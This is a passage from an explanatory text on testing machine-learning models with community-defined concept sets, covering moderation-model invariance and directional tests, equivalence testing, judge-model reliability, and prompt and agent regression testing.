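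Discussion usually helps annotators decide which examples belong to a concept. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), people trained as a group to label comments for a benchmark, and their agreement score was on average 0.248 higher than that of crowdworkers who labelled in the traditional way. Several said that hearing how colleagues read the comments had helped them refine their own approach. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) concluded that guidelines and examples weren't enough for labelling anti-autistic language, because they didn't account for people's different perspectives. The annotators also needed group discussions to understand one another. One difficulty was a slur that people use against both autistic people and those with intellectual disabilities. The researchers argue that a sentence containing the slur can count as anti-autistic even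 if it doesn't target autistic people directly.

Higher agreement may also mean that the minority gave in. It is safer for people to label the examples alone first and save a record of those labels, then discuss the differences. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the group cleared up a misunderstanding or talked somebody out of a reasonable view.

Many projects settle disagreements by majority vote. This works well when the disagreements come from mistakes, but it can erase a real difference between communities. Suppose three moderators from a community that enjoys banter and two from a stricter one are choosing examples of "personal attacks" from a pool of 150 comments. All five choose the 100 plain insults. Only the stricter pair chooses the other 50, which are comments like "you absolute muppet", so the vote excludes them all.

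Now suppose the model flags 90 of the plain insults and 10 of the friendly ones. It misses 10% of the comments in the set the majority chose. By the stricter community's definition, it misses 50 of 150 comments, or 33%. However, that community would see only the 10% figure.

An overall agreement score wouldn't reveal the cause of the disagreement. On the 50 disputed comments, only four of the ten possible pairs of moderators agree, which could easily be mistaken for carelessness. Comparing pairs within and across communities would show the pattern, because the moderators always agree within a community and never across the two. Screening out unreliable labellers would make matters worse. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that vague guidelines lead people to interpret a concept differently, and that trying to detect poor work doesn't fix this and can penalise honest workers.

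The alternative is a separate set for each community. Suresh and colleagues suggest that each group could specify, for example, which comments it considers sexist and how a model should treat them. Developers could then combine these tests into something like a benchmark to show which groups a model serves well. To limit the extra work, the communities can record their own decisions about one shared pool of comments, which the target model only has to process once.

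Somebody still has to choose who speaks for a community. Its moderators and the women who post there may disagree about what is sexist, and splitting the set again for every disagreement would eventually leave sets too small to use. It is reasonable to stop splitting once the people in each group mostly agree. The comments the groups disagree about are worth keeping as a separate set, because some group will disagree with whatever a shared model does with them.

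## Turning a concept set into a test

Once the concept set is ready, the tester can state what the target model should do with it. Suresh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. An *output test* requires a particular output, such as flagging every xenophobic attack. An *invariance test* requires the model's outputs to stay about the same, for example when somebody adds "lol" to each attack. A *directional test* requires the outputs to differ in a stated direction. For example, the model should be more likely to flag xenophobic attacks than civil discussion.

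### Output tests and pass marks

The moderation models in the Kaleidoscope study give each comment a probability of removal, f(a). Suppose a model flags a comment when this probability reaches a cutoff c. If it should flag everything in a set A, then

share passed = comments in A with f(a) ≥ c ÷ all comments in A

and the failure rate is the rest. For a set like "civil discussion about race", the tester counts the comments below the cutoff instead. Both tests should use the same cutoff, because lowering it improves the result on attacks and worsens it on civil discussion.

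The tester also needs a pass mark, since hardly any model gets every comment right. The r/TIFU moderator who collected 85 fake callouts found that the model flagged a little under two thirds of them. The moderator was delighted with this score, which would be poor on most benchmarks, because a model that flagged so many was "outperforming all the moderators out there". Another participant, who planned to use the model alongside a human moderator, accepted 80% on a set of disrespectful comments.

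Comparing the model with existing moderation is sensible, but nobody measured how many fake callouts the human moderators caught. The participants also decided what was acceptable after seeing the results, when it is easy to justify whatever score the model got. To make the evaluation a real test, a moderator could write down a threshold beforehand, such as "at least 60%, or we don't use it".

### Comparing two sets, or one set before and after an edit

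Invariance and directional tests both need a difference to measure, and there are two ways to get one. In a *concept-level comparison*, the tester compares two sets, A and B, that they gathered separately:

D = mean of f(a) over A − mean of f(b) over B

In an *instance-level comparison*, the tester applies the same edit, t, to every example in one set and compares each example with its edited version:

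D = mean of [f(t(a)) − f(a)] over A

Next the tester chooses a threshold, e, for how large a difference matters. The tests are then:

- invariance: |D| < e
- directional, if the output should be higher: D > e
- directional, if the output should be lower: D < −e

For example, a model should probably be as likely to flag anti-Asian attacks as anti-Semitic ones (concept-level invariance). Replacing "you" with "you prick" in a civil comment should make the model more likely to flag it (instance-level direction).

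The bars around D mean that its sign doesn't matter. The Kaleidoscope paper leaves them out, and so does Suresh's 2023 thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, which includes the same work. Their instance-level formula subtracts the edited score from the original and requires the result to be less than e. If an edit raises every probability by 0.26, the result is −0.26, which is less than any positive threshold, so the model passes. The printed directional formulas have a similar error and work for only one of the two directions. These are probably notation errors, since the software shows users the actual difference, but anyone who copies the formulas into code will get wrong answers.

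### A worked example

Suppose a set holds four attacks, and the tester adds a polite closing phrase to each.

| Comment | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The mean probability falls by 0.25, which exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the model fails the invariance test. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model flags all four comments before the edit and only two afterwards, so the share it flags falls by 50 percentage points.

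The two figures can differ a lot. If the four comments had started at 0.99 and fallen to 0.74, the mean would have dropped by the same 25 points, but the model would still have flagged all of them. Both are worth reporting, because the change in probability is a more sensitive measure and the change in flags is what the community would notice.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the edit had raised two probabilities by 0.25 and lowered two by 0.25, D would be zero and the model would pass, even though every probability changed. Kaleidoscope shows a histogram of the individual changes, which would reveal this. A tester without the software can average the changes, ignoring their signs.

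### Significance and size

Any difference may be partly due to which comments happened to be in the set. Kaleidoscope therefore runs a t-test, which divides D by its standard error, an estimate of how much D would vary from one sample of comments to another. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true average difference were zero. By convention, people call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

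Suresh uses a paired t-test for instance-level comparisons and an unpaired one for concept-level comparisons. In the worked example, the four changes are all close to −0.25, so their standard error is only 0.03 and p is about 0.003. If the same eight probabilities came from two separate sets of four comments, the difference would still be 25 points, but it would no longer be significant, because the wide variation within each set would raise the standard error to 0.11 and p to about 0.07.

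Suresh and colleagues use a size threshold as well as a p-value because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If a model's probabilities fell by half a percentage point across 10,000 comments, the t-test might well detect the change, but it would be too small to matter to moderators.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A model should not pass an invariance test just because the t-test finds no significant difference. In the example with two separate sets, that rule would pass a model whose average outputs were 25 points apart. It would also make the test easier to pass with small sets, so a company that wanted its model to pass could use four comments per set instead of 400.

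It is a common mistake to conclude that there is no effect because a result isn't significant. The study may only have been too small to detect the effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in a psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a result that wasn't significant.

An equivalence test makes the tester produce evidence that the difference is small. It comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The tester first chooses a margin, Δ, which can be the same as the threshold e. The usual method then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −Δ or lower, and the other whether they rule out Δ or higher:

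t₁ = (D + Δ) / SE  and  t₂ = (D − Δ) / SE

Here SE is the standard error of D. For large sets and the usual 5% level, the tester can conclude that the outputs are equivalent if t₁ is above 1.65 and t₂ is below −1.65. An easier way to do the same thing is to calculate the 90% confidence interval, D ± 1.65 × SE, and see whether all of it lies between −Δ and Δ. (It is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.)

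Running an ordinary t-test as well gives four possible results. With a margin of 5 points, they might look like this:

| Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Equivalent, with no significant difference |
| 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | Significantly different, but too little to matter |
| 12 points | 7 to 17 | Significantly different and not equivalent |
| 2 points | −6 to 10 | Undetermined |

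A tester who relied on the t-test alone would treat the rows for 1 point and 2 points as the same result. But in the row for 2 points, the true difference could easily be 8 points, so the tester can conclude only that the test needs more examples.

Showing equivalence may take a lot more comments. Suppose the probabilities in each set have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the model treats the two sets alike. By Lakens's formula, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 617 comments per set. A margin of 10 points takes about 154. The sets in the Kaleidoscope study had 122 comments on average, so most concept-level comparisons of that size could establish only rough equivalence. Instance-level comparisons need far fewer comments. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, 35 comments are enough for a margin of 5 points.

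The margin should depend on what would matter in practice. Moderators of a subreddit that gets 1,000 attacks a month might accept 20 extra misses for one group but not 100, which suggests a margin between 2 and 10 points on the share flagged. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points to test whether eight models with similar results are equivalent. The gap between those models and another group in the study was 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The paper also repeats the analysis with margins of 3 and 7 points, which is a good way to show how much the result depends on the margin.

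Testers should fix the margin before they see the results. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) set a margin of 10 points in advance in *NOLLI*, which compared language models' accuracy on the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean. They found differences ranging from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5 points in favour of English, and concluded that accuracy in the two languages was equivalent. Someone who cares about a 5-point gap shouldn't accept that conclusion for every model.

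### "Thanks for reading"

Only four of the 13 participants in the Kaleidoscope study tried invariance or directional tests, but they found some striking failures. The models are old, so the results are mainly useful as examples of what such tests can find.

One participant built a set of "white supremacist dog whistles", comments whose racist meaning is clear mainly to people who know the code. Adding "thanks for reading" to the end of each comment lowered Detoxify's average probability of moderation by 21% (probably percentage points, since the software displays differences in average probability). The phrase made no difference to the TweetNLP model. The participant wanted to look further into TweetNLP because "the first [Detoxify] is pretty problematic".

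Another participant collected random harmless comments and added "Yes, I'm gay" to each. This raised the probability of moderation by 26.2% for Detoxify and by 52.4% for TweetNLP, the model that had looked better before. An invariance test covers only one edit on one set, so a model that ignores polite phrases may still react strongly to the word "gay".

Besides adding that word, the participant's edit attached a personal statement to unrelated comments, and a model might react to any abrupt change of subject. Adding "Yes, I'm married" to the same comments would help separate the two explanations. If that raised the probability by only 2 points, the word "gay" would account for nearly all of the increase.

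### Homophobic and transphobic attacks

One participant tried both kinds of comparison on the same question. They built separate sets of homophobic and transphobic attacks and specified that the model should treat them the same. The model was 25.3% less likely to moderate the transphobic ones. When they instead replaced "gay" with "trans" in each homophobic attack, they found no significant difference.

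These results are compatible. Suppose a model flags 90% of attacks that contain swearing and 50% of those that don't, whoever the target is. If 80% of the homophobic attacks contain swearing but only 20% of the transphobic ones do, the model will flag

- homophobic attacks: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%
- transphobic attacks: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

The gap is 24 points. But changing "gay" to "trans" leaves the swearing where it was, so the edit makes no difference at all.

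The instance-level comparison holds everything constant except the edit, so if the outputs change, the edit caused it. But edited examples are less realistic. Suresh and colleagues point out that anti-Semitic and anti-Asian comments differ in complex ways, and swapping "Jewish" for "Asian" won't turn one into the other. Likewise, people attack trans people over things like toilets and sports teams, which rarely come up in attacks on gay people, so a set of edited homophobic comments would miss these attacks.

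The concept-level comparison uses real comments, so it captures these differences, but it can't separate them. The gap might come from the target of the attack, the amount of swearing, the length of the comments or how subtle they are. It might even come from how the tester built the sets. If they found the homophobic attacks by searching for slurs and the transphobic ones by searching for "trans", the homophobic set would be easier for the model regardless of how it treated the two groups.

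Which result matters more depends on the decision. The participant was glad that the model passed the word-swap test but had doubts about using it, because the comparison of real comments was closer to what would happen in the community. Those doubts seem right, because if the sets are typical, trans users would get less protection even though the word "trans" isn't the cause. But a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know the cause, and could start by comparing only comments of similar length, with and without swearing.

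The word swap is also weaker evidence of invariance than it looks. Suresh and colleagues found no significant difference, but they don't report an equivalence test or a confidence interval. The edit leaves many homophobic attacks unchanged because they don't contain the word "gay". If 30 of 120 comments contain it, and the edit lowers the model's probability by 20 percentage points on each, the average over the set falls by 5 points. The tester should calculate the difference using only the comments that the edit changed.

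### Scoring free text

A chatbot produces an answer instead of a probability, so the tester has to turn the answer into a number. A short program can sometimes do this, for example by checking whether the reply mentions a competitor's product. Most requirements need judgment, so the tester writes criteria for them. "The answer is helpful" is too vague for two people to apply in the same way. A better criterion is "The answer gives the number of days' leave in the policy document and adds nothing the document doesn't support." All the formulas above still work if an answer scores 1 when it meets the criterion and 0 otherwise.

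People can score a few hundred answers this way. For more, testers usually use a *judge model*, a language model that reads each answer and scores it against the criteria. How far they can trust it depends on the criterion. Tan and colleagues had two people label 108 answers on 14 criteria, then measured how well several judge models agreed with those labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When one prompt asked for several criteria at once, the best judge scored 0.82 on bias but only 0.17 on coherence, and no judge was best on every criterion.

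Rewriting these combined prompts didn't help. Asking about one criterion at a time raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.56 for empathy and from 0.34 to 0.38 for verbosity. These small gains may be partly luck, since the researchers used the same 108 answers to pick the best of several prompts and models and to measure agreement.

By default, their tool uses only judges whose macro F1 score against the human labels is above 0.5. For each label, F1 combines the share of true cases the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it uses that label. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across labels. With two equally common labels, random guessing scores about 0.5, so this threshold excludes terrible judges but can still admit mediocre ones. Teams can set a higher threshold, and should do so for anything important.

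Chatbots also tend to give different answers to the same prompt, so if a tester edits a prompt and the answer changes, the edit may not be the cause. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) collects several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the edited one, and measures how far apart the two groups are in meaning. It then repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups. If the random groups are rarely as far apart as the real ones, the edit probably made a difference. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the answers are the same. If the result is significant, it shows only that the meaning changed, and a person or a judge model still has to decide whether the new answers are acceptable.

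### Bloom's score and its cutoff

Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, has a judge model score each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target model showed the behaviour being tested. Its main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. For an unwanted behaviour such as delusional sycophancy, this is a failure rate.

As with the probabilities, a cutoff can exaggerate or hide a change. If every conversation scores 6 with one model and 7 with another, the failure rate goes from 0% to 100%. If every conversation scores 2 with one model and 6 with another, the failure rate stays at 0%. Bloom can also report the average score, which would show the size of both changes.

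Gupta and colleagues checked the judging by scoring 40 conversations themselves and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when a judge ranks the conversations in the same order as the researchers did. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. These two may have had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions based on these models' mistakes.

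A correlation of 0.86 is high, but it only measures how similarly the judge and the humans rank the conversations, and the failure rate depends on the scores themselves. A judge that scored every conversation two points too low would have a perfect rank correlation but miss every conversation that deserved a 7 or 8. So Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the researchers found no systematic error. Some of those conversations were full of jargon, and others were borderline examples of the behaviour.

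The main limitation is that the 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, so there were only three or four for each. The researchers also chose conversations from across the range of scores, and conversations are easier to rank when some are extreme. Ranking would be harder for a target model whose conversations mostly score between 5 and 8. Anybody using Bloom for a new concept should score some conversations by hand, especially ones near the cutoff.

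Scoring the same conversation again is an easier check, but it finds only inconsistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. When judges scored each of 50 conversations five times, the Claude models hardly ever changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal on some behaviours. Gupta and colleagues also warn against using Bloom where there is an objectively correct answer, such as whether a piece of code works, because the judge may not be able to tell.

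### Judges that miss the cultural context

The people who label the 40 conversations also have a point of view. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, to judge short scenarios involving an AI system. In one, a user blamed an illness on *usog*, a Filipino folk belief. The AI rejected this explanation but helped the user keep a log that mentioned it, and people had to say whether the AI was encouraging a delusion.

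The scenarios covered 11 questions of this kind. The majority view was the same in all 12 countries on only one question, and on four the majority said yes in some countries and no in others. People in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for instance, were stricter about stereotypes. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.633 for agreement with the majority in each country, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge models tended to give the same verdict for every country, even when people's verdicts varied.

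Some of this variation may not be cultural. Five people are too few to represent a country, and a language model had adapted the scenarios to each country, so people in different countries weren't always judging the same text. The judges also agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with one another, so a judge's low agreement with people in other countries may reflect disagreement among those people rather than a fault in the judge.

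Ayad and colleagues then used an extended version of Bloom to test 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average political bias score was 8.78 out of 10 when the scenarios mentioned no country, but 2.72 across the 12 countries. A tester who had used only one of these two types of scenario would have judged the model either strongly biased or hardly biased, depending on the type.

This concept-level comparison has all the usual problems. The general scenarios were mostly about American conservatives and progressives, while many of the local ones were about religion or colonial history. The model may be more even-handed on those subjects, but the local scenarios may also have been less provocative, or the judge may have been worse at recognising bias in less familiar disputes.

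An error of that last kind can make two sets appear to differ when they don't. Suppose half the answers in each set are unacceptable, and the judge misses 10% of the bad answers in one set and 30% in the other. The measured failure rates will be 45% and 35%, so the model will appear to do better on the set where the judge misses more. Checking the judge on an even mix of both sets would show that it misses 20% of bad answers on average, which would hide the problem. The tester needs to check the judge on a separate sample from each set, scored by people who know the subject.

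## Using concept sets as a specification while the system changes

A test on a concept set is also a statement of what somebody wants from a model. "The model should flag at least 60% of fake callouts" is a requirement that a moderator can show to colleagues or to the company selling the model, and they can argue about it before anyone runs the test. The comments in the set show what the moderator means by a fake callout. The moderator can rerun the test when the company releases a new version.

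### Tests as a contract

Treating such tests as part of a contract builds on *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020). In their account, a person trusts an AI model if they believe it will keep to a contract and they accept the risk that it won't. The contract can cover anything useful, such as not discriminating by race, but it has to be explicit.

They call trust *warranted* when the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. If a moderator trusts a model because of its polished interface, the trust is unwarranted, even if the model is good. One way to check is to make the model worse and see whether people trust it less. Suresh and colleagues didn't measure trust in their study, because they thought such measurements would mean little until people had used the system for some time.

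Writing down a requirement doesn't make trust in the model warranted. As *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, somebody can believe that a model will keep to a contract for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy it is. Somebody also has to run a good test. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the examples must have correct labels and represent the cases the contract covers, those cases must not change much over time, and a pass must mean that the model can keep the contract. A piracy test made up only of comments containing "torrent" would not meet the last condition, since a simple word filter could pass it.

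They also give an example of why separate results for each concept are useful. A model that gets half of all yes-or-no cases right is no better than guessing overall, but if its users know which kinds of case it gets right, they can rely on it for those.

The comparison with a contract is imperfect because often only one side has agreed to it. Jacovi and colleagues like the word partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, but Detoxify's developers never promised anyone that it would catch fake callouts. For a moderator choosing between existing models, the tests are more like a buyer's checklist. A team that writes its own prompts can keep changing the system until it passes the tests.

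### What counted as good enough

The r/TIFU moderator who tested fake callouts was pleased with the result on a set of 85 comments. The Kaleidoscope paper gives this result as both 63% and 65% in the same sentence. The difference is about two comments, so the moderator would presumably have been pleased with either figure.

The rate people would accept depended on their alternative. For this moderator, the alternative was human moderators, who seemed to catch even fewer. The participant who accepted 80% on disrespectful comments found it "incredibly hard to moderate on my own". Several others didn't mind if the model missed milder violations, because they expected a human moderator to keep checking. That reasoning fails if the human stops checking, which may become more likely as people get used to the model.

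It also depended on what the model would be used for. The participant whose model flagged 8% of piracy comments and 98% of personal attacks doubted that it would suit r/movies, but he could have considered using it there only for personal attacks and leaving piracy to human moderators.

Catching most violations isn't enough to justify using a model, because it may also flag too many harmless comments. Suppose r/TIFU gets 1,000 comments a day, and ten are fake callouts. A model that flags 65% of the callouts and 5% of everything else would send the moderators six or seven callouts a day, along with about 50 harmless comments. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time the moderators have, so a useful contract also needs to limit false alarms.

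### Revising a prompt and rerunning the tests

A moderator usually has to use a model like Detoxify as it is. A team that builds on a language model can change the model's behaviour in seconds by editing the prompt, but each edit may break something that used to work. Software developers guard against this with *regression tests*, which they rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works.

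Lee and Kahng, whose interviews with practitioners had turned up constant small edits to prompts, built a system in which the prompt and the tests develop together. They illustrate it with a bank's chatbot that should answer only questions about finance:

1. **Find a failure.** A language model reads the current prompt and writes requests that the prompt doesn't clearly cover. One asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses because it treats this as a question about employment, and the user marks the refusal as incorrect.
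2. **Write a reason.** The user explains what was wrong, for example that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even when they come up in connection with work. The system suggests two reasons, which the user can accept or replace.
3. **Generate three neighbouring cases.** These share the feature named in the reason but vary the circumstances. The user marks the chatbot's responses to them. If it handles some of them well, the reason may be too broad.
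4. **Revise the prompt.** The system proposes a new instruction based on the failure, the reason and the user's labels. The user can accept it, edit it or write a different one.
5. **Rerun the whole set.** The four new cases join the test set, and the system runs the revised prompt on everything in it. A judge model scores the new responses, using the user's earlier labels as a guide, and the user can overrule it.

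The system shows the old and new responses side by side, so users can spot new failures that an overall score can hide. Suppose a revision fixes seven cases in a set of 40 and breaks three. The pass rate rises by ten percentage points, but three kinds of request that used to work may no longer work. The improvement may also be due to chance. If each changed result were equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time. Running the old prompt twice shows how many results change without any edits.

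The neighbouring cases can miss side effects of a new instruction, because the system instructs the language model to keep the same trigger and not to widen the scope. For the credit score question, all three neighbouring cases would probably be questions that the chatbot should answer. None would reveal that the new instruction had also led the chatbot to accept requests to rewrite a CV from anyone who mentions their credit score, so the user has to think of that case separately.

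Old tests also need to be reviewed when the policy changes. If the bank starts offering careers advice, some of the expected refusals will become wrong, and a test may fail only because nobody has updated it.

### The 16-person study

Lee and Kahng first tried the loop on simulated users who followed fixed rules, such as rejecting all profanity, or allowing harsh language but not threats. After one round, the revised prompt agreed with the simulated users on 50% of 20 real comments, up from 40%. Agreement reached only 43% without the reasons and neighbouring cases, so those steps seem to help. In a separate run of eight rounds, agreement rose from 41% to 59%, with little improvement towards the end. The final prompt still disagreed with the simulated users on about two in five comments, although the researchers had deliberately included many borderline ones.

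The researchers then recruited 16 people through university mailing lists in South Korea. Each person had up to ten minutes to write a moderation prompt for a campus forum and another ten for one covering restaurant reviews. They wrote one prompt with the full system and the other with a plain version that had a prompt editor and a table for entering their own test comments. After each task, they labelled 20 real comments that they had not used when writing the prompt, and the researchers checked how well the prompt's decisions matched those labels.

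| | Full system | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the participant's labels (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Average number of test items | 14.19 | 7.94 |
| Share of items that exposed a failure | 51.9% | 26.7% |

The difference in F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.024). With the plain version, four people's final prompts made the same 20 decisions as their starting prompt. With the full system, everyone's final prompt changed at least one decision.

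The averages for test items appear to include three examples that the researchers gave everyone. Without them, the full system has 179 items, the number used to calculate the 51.9%. The same subtraction gives 79 for the plain version, but the paper uses 86. The discrepancy hardly matters, because using 79 would raise the share of items that exposed a failure only from 26.7% to 29%.

Neither share is an estimate of how often the prompts would fail in use, because the full system looks for difficult cases and then generates more like the ones that failed. The F1 scores are better evidence that the prompts improved, but the test had only 20 comments, three of them clear violations, so one or two decisions could shift a person's score considerably.

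The plain version also had no AI assistance, so the improvement might come from the loop or simply from having a language model to suggest test cases and wording. Adding an ordinary chatbot to the plain version would have helped separate these two explanations.

Participants labelled the 20 comments after they had finished writing, and their criteria may have drifted by then. Someone who had just accepted several of the system's suggested reasons might apply them when labelling, which would raise the F1 score even if the prompt was no closer to what they originally wanted. The researchers could have reduced this problem by collecting labels before the task as well.

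Ten minutes is also too short to show how well the loop works with a large set and dozens of rules, some of which conflict. One participant already wanted to hide test items whose results hadn't changed. Another worried that the judge model's scores would lead some users to stop thinking for themselves.

### Repairs that cause new failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg used AdaTest, their tool for finding failures, to repair the underlying model rather than edit its prompt. They *fine-tuned* the model (trained it a little further on new examples) using the tests it had failed, then searched for failures again.

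In one case, the second search found an error that fine-tuning had introduced. A sentiment classifier had been rating neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. Fine-tuning corrected this, but the classifier then often rated negative statements about immigration, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. It had apparently learned to treat the subject as a sign of neutrality. The original tests contained only neutral statements, so they couldn't detect the new error. Training on both kinds of statement fixed it.

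Ribeiro and Lundberg checked how common such side effects were by repairing two models, a sentiment classifier and one that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. For six topics per model, they fine-tuned the model on either examples from CheckList's templates or tests from several rounds of AdaTest. They counted a topic as fixed if its failure rate fell below 20%, and as broken if it rose above 20%.

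Repairs with AdaTest nearly always fixed the intended topics, and some others, without breaking any. Training on template examples often broke other topics. Training on tests from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to break them, which suggests that the repeated rounds matter, not just the more varied sentences. On a harder set of question pairs from another source, accuracy was 44.4% before repair, 32.9% after training on templates and 53.8% after AdaTest. Accuracy on the usual validation data fell by less than one percentage point with either method, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen almost no difference between them.

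A team at a large software company had the same problem with a model that detects tasks in emails and meeting notes. Once the model had learned that "the experiment will be run next week" describes a task, it started flagging "the event will be attended by the dean" as one. The next round of testing caught this error too.

### Tests that become training data

Once developers train a model on a test, passing that test no longer shows that the model can handle new examples, because it may have learned only those sentences and not the concept. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept that training on the tests "invalidates" them, but don't see this as a serious problem because AdaTest can easily produce more. This helps less when examples are hard to find, as they are for a moderator who has found only 20 examples of disguised racism in a year of comments.

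The team measured the result for the task-detection model on two datasets from sources they hadn't used for training. The F1 scores rose from 0.51 and 0.54 to about 0.77 on both. The team's earlier repair, which used examples from GPT-3 without the repeated testing, had reached 0.66.

How far a repair carries over depends on how different the new examples are. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found this in *Checking HateCheck*, where they trained BERT, an early language model, on parts of the HateCheck test suite. The suite has 29 kinds of test, grouped into 11 broader classes such as negation. They repeatedly left part of the suite out of the training, then compared the model's performance on that part with that of models trained only on ordinary tweets.

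| What they tested the model on | Effect of training on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| New sentences from a random split | Large improvement |
| A target group left out of training | Improvement |
| A kind of test left out of training | Smaller improvement |
| A whole class of tests left out of training | No significant change |
| Ordinary tweets | Significantly worse |

The improvement carried over to new groups more easily than to new kinds of test, probably because HateCheck's templates change only the name of the group. It didn't carry over to ordinary tweets at all. In one harmless tweet, somebody asked for a scholarship, typing a space between every letter. The model gave this tweet a 98% probability of being harmless before the training and 1% afterwards. A developer who looked only at the random split would have concluded the training was a great success.

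BERT is small by current standards, and editing a prompt won't erase what a large model learned from tweets. But a prompt can still fit its tests too closely. In Lee and Kahng's study, nine of the 16 participants put concrete examples in the prompts they wrote with the full system. If an example appears in both the prompt and the test set, passing that test shows little more than that the model can recognise the example.

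The usual protection is to set aside part of the concept set before any repair. The HateCheck results suggest reserving whole kinds of example instead of a random sample. For example, a team could use attacks on immigrants to improve a model and keep the anti-Asian attacks for the final test. If the team keeps checking the reserved examples and adjusting the prompt until they pass, those examples become part of the repair too and no longer work as a separate test.

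### Testing agents on both sides of a rule

The repaired sentiment classifier needed tests with both neutral and negative statements about immigration. Testing both sides of a rule matters even more for AI agents that can issue refunds or cancel bookings, because those actions may be impossible to undo.

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing such agents at the boundaries of their policies. A boundary separates requests that the agent must handle differently. In one example, a bank's agent may change an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. The agent may raise a customer's cash withdrawal limit if they give their date of birth and phone number, but must first ask for another detail if they give only their date of birth.

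The method needs no access to the written policy. A language model poses as a customer and talks to the agent. A language model then extracts rules from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a booking must be in the same cabin class". It writes a test for each rule, then produces variations of it by following instructions such as "omit one required input". A judge model decides whether the agent passes.

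This approach uses the agent's own replies as the standard for correct behaviour. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent follows its policy in most conversations. If it wrongly tells every customer that refunds need a manager's approval, the tests may require it to keep doing so. The method is therefore better at detecting changes in an agent's behaviour than at determining whether the original behaviour was right. When the researchers had a language model check the tests against the agents' prompts, tools and reference documents, 63% to 83% were valid and had full support for the expected behaviour, depending on the type of business. A team should compare the rest with its policy before relying on them.

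To see how well the tests work as regression tests, the researchers made eight faulty copies each of an airline agent and a retail agent, rewriting one passage of the policy in each copy. The tests caught all eight faults in the airline agent but only four in the retail agent. The missed faults included changes to how the retail agent identifies customers and which reasons it accepts for cancelling an order. An earlier method, AgentEval, caught five airline faults and two retail faults, though it had fewer than a third as many tests. All the faults came from rewritten policy text, so the results don't show how well the tests would catch problems caused by a new underlying model.

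Fewer than a quarter of the boundaries had tests on both sides. This is a serious gap, because an agent that refused every request would pass every test where refusal was the right answer.

### Results that nobody acts on

Even a good test may not lead to improvement. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, and 17 had trouble turning their results into changes to the product. The researchers call this the *results-actionability gap*.

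Sometimes the result was too vague. One woman told a team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team took this seriously but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its answers. In other cases the result was precise but had too many possible causes. A poor answer might come from the prompt, the model, its settings or the search that finds documents for it. One practitioner explained that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to improve if you don't know what caused it.

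Concept sets make test results more specific, but they help less with finding the cause of a failure. "The chatbot gets 40% of questions about parental leave wrong" is a much better starting point than a score of 4.6 out of ten, and the team can read the failed answers. But the chatbot may have misread the leave policy or received an old version of it. Lee and Kahng's loop always ends with a change to the prompt, so a team that relied on it might write a new instruction about parental leave when it should have replaced the document.

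van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect before making the next change. A fixed concept set suits this well because the team can run the same questions each time. They also suggest deciding early on, for each part of the system, how it is most likely to fail, how the team will notice and what it could adjust. They base this advice on what worked for some of the teams they interviewed and on related research, and they haven't tested it in a controlled comparison.

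Some teams knew about a problem and did not act on it. One practitioner asked colleagues whether they would withdraw their product if it scored badly on keeping to its source documents, and nobody answered. Another described teams that found problems late and launched anyway.

A team can make this harder to do by attaching a consequence to each test before seeing the results. For example, it could agree that if the chatbot gets more than 5% of questions about parental leave wrong, staff will answer questions on that topic until somebody fixes the problem. The test would then be more like a real contract, which usually sets out what happens if one side breaks it.

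## What a failure rate on a concept set measures

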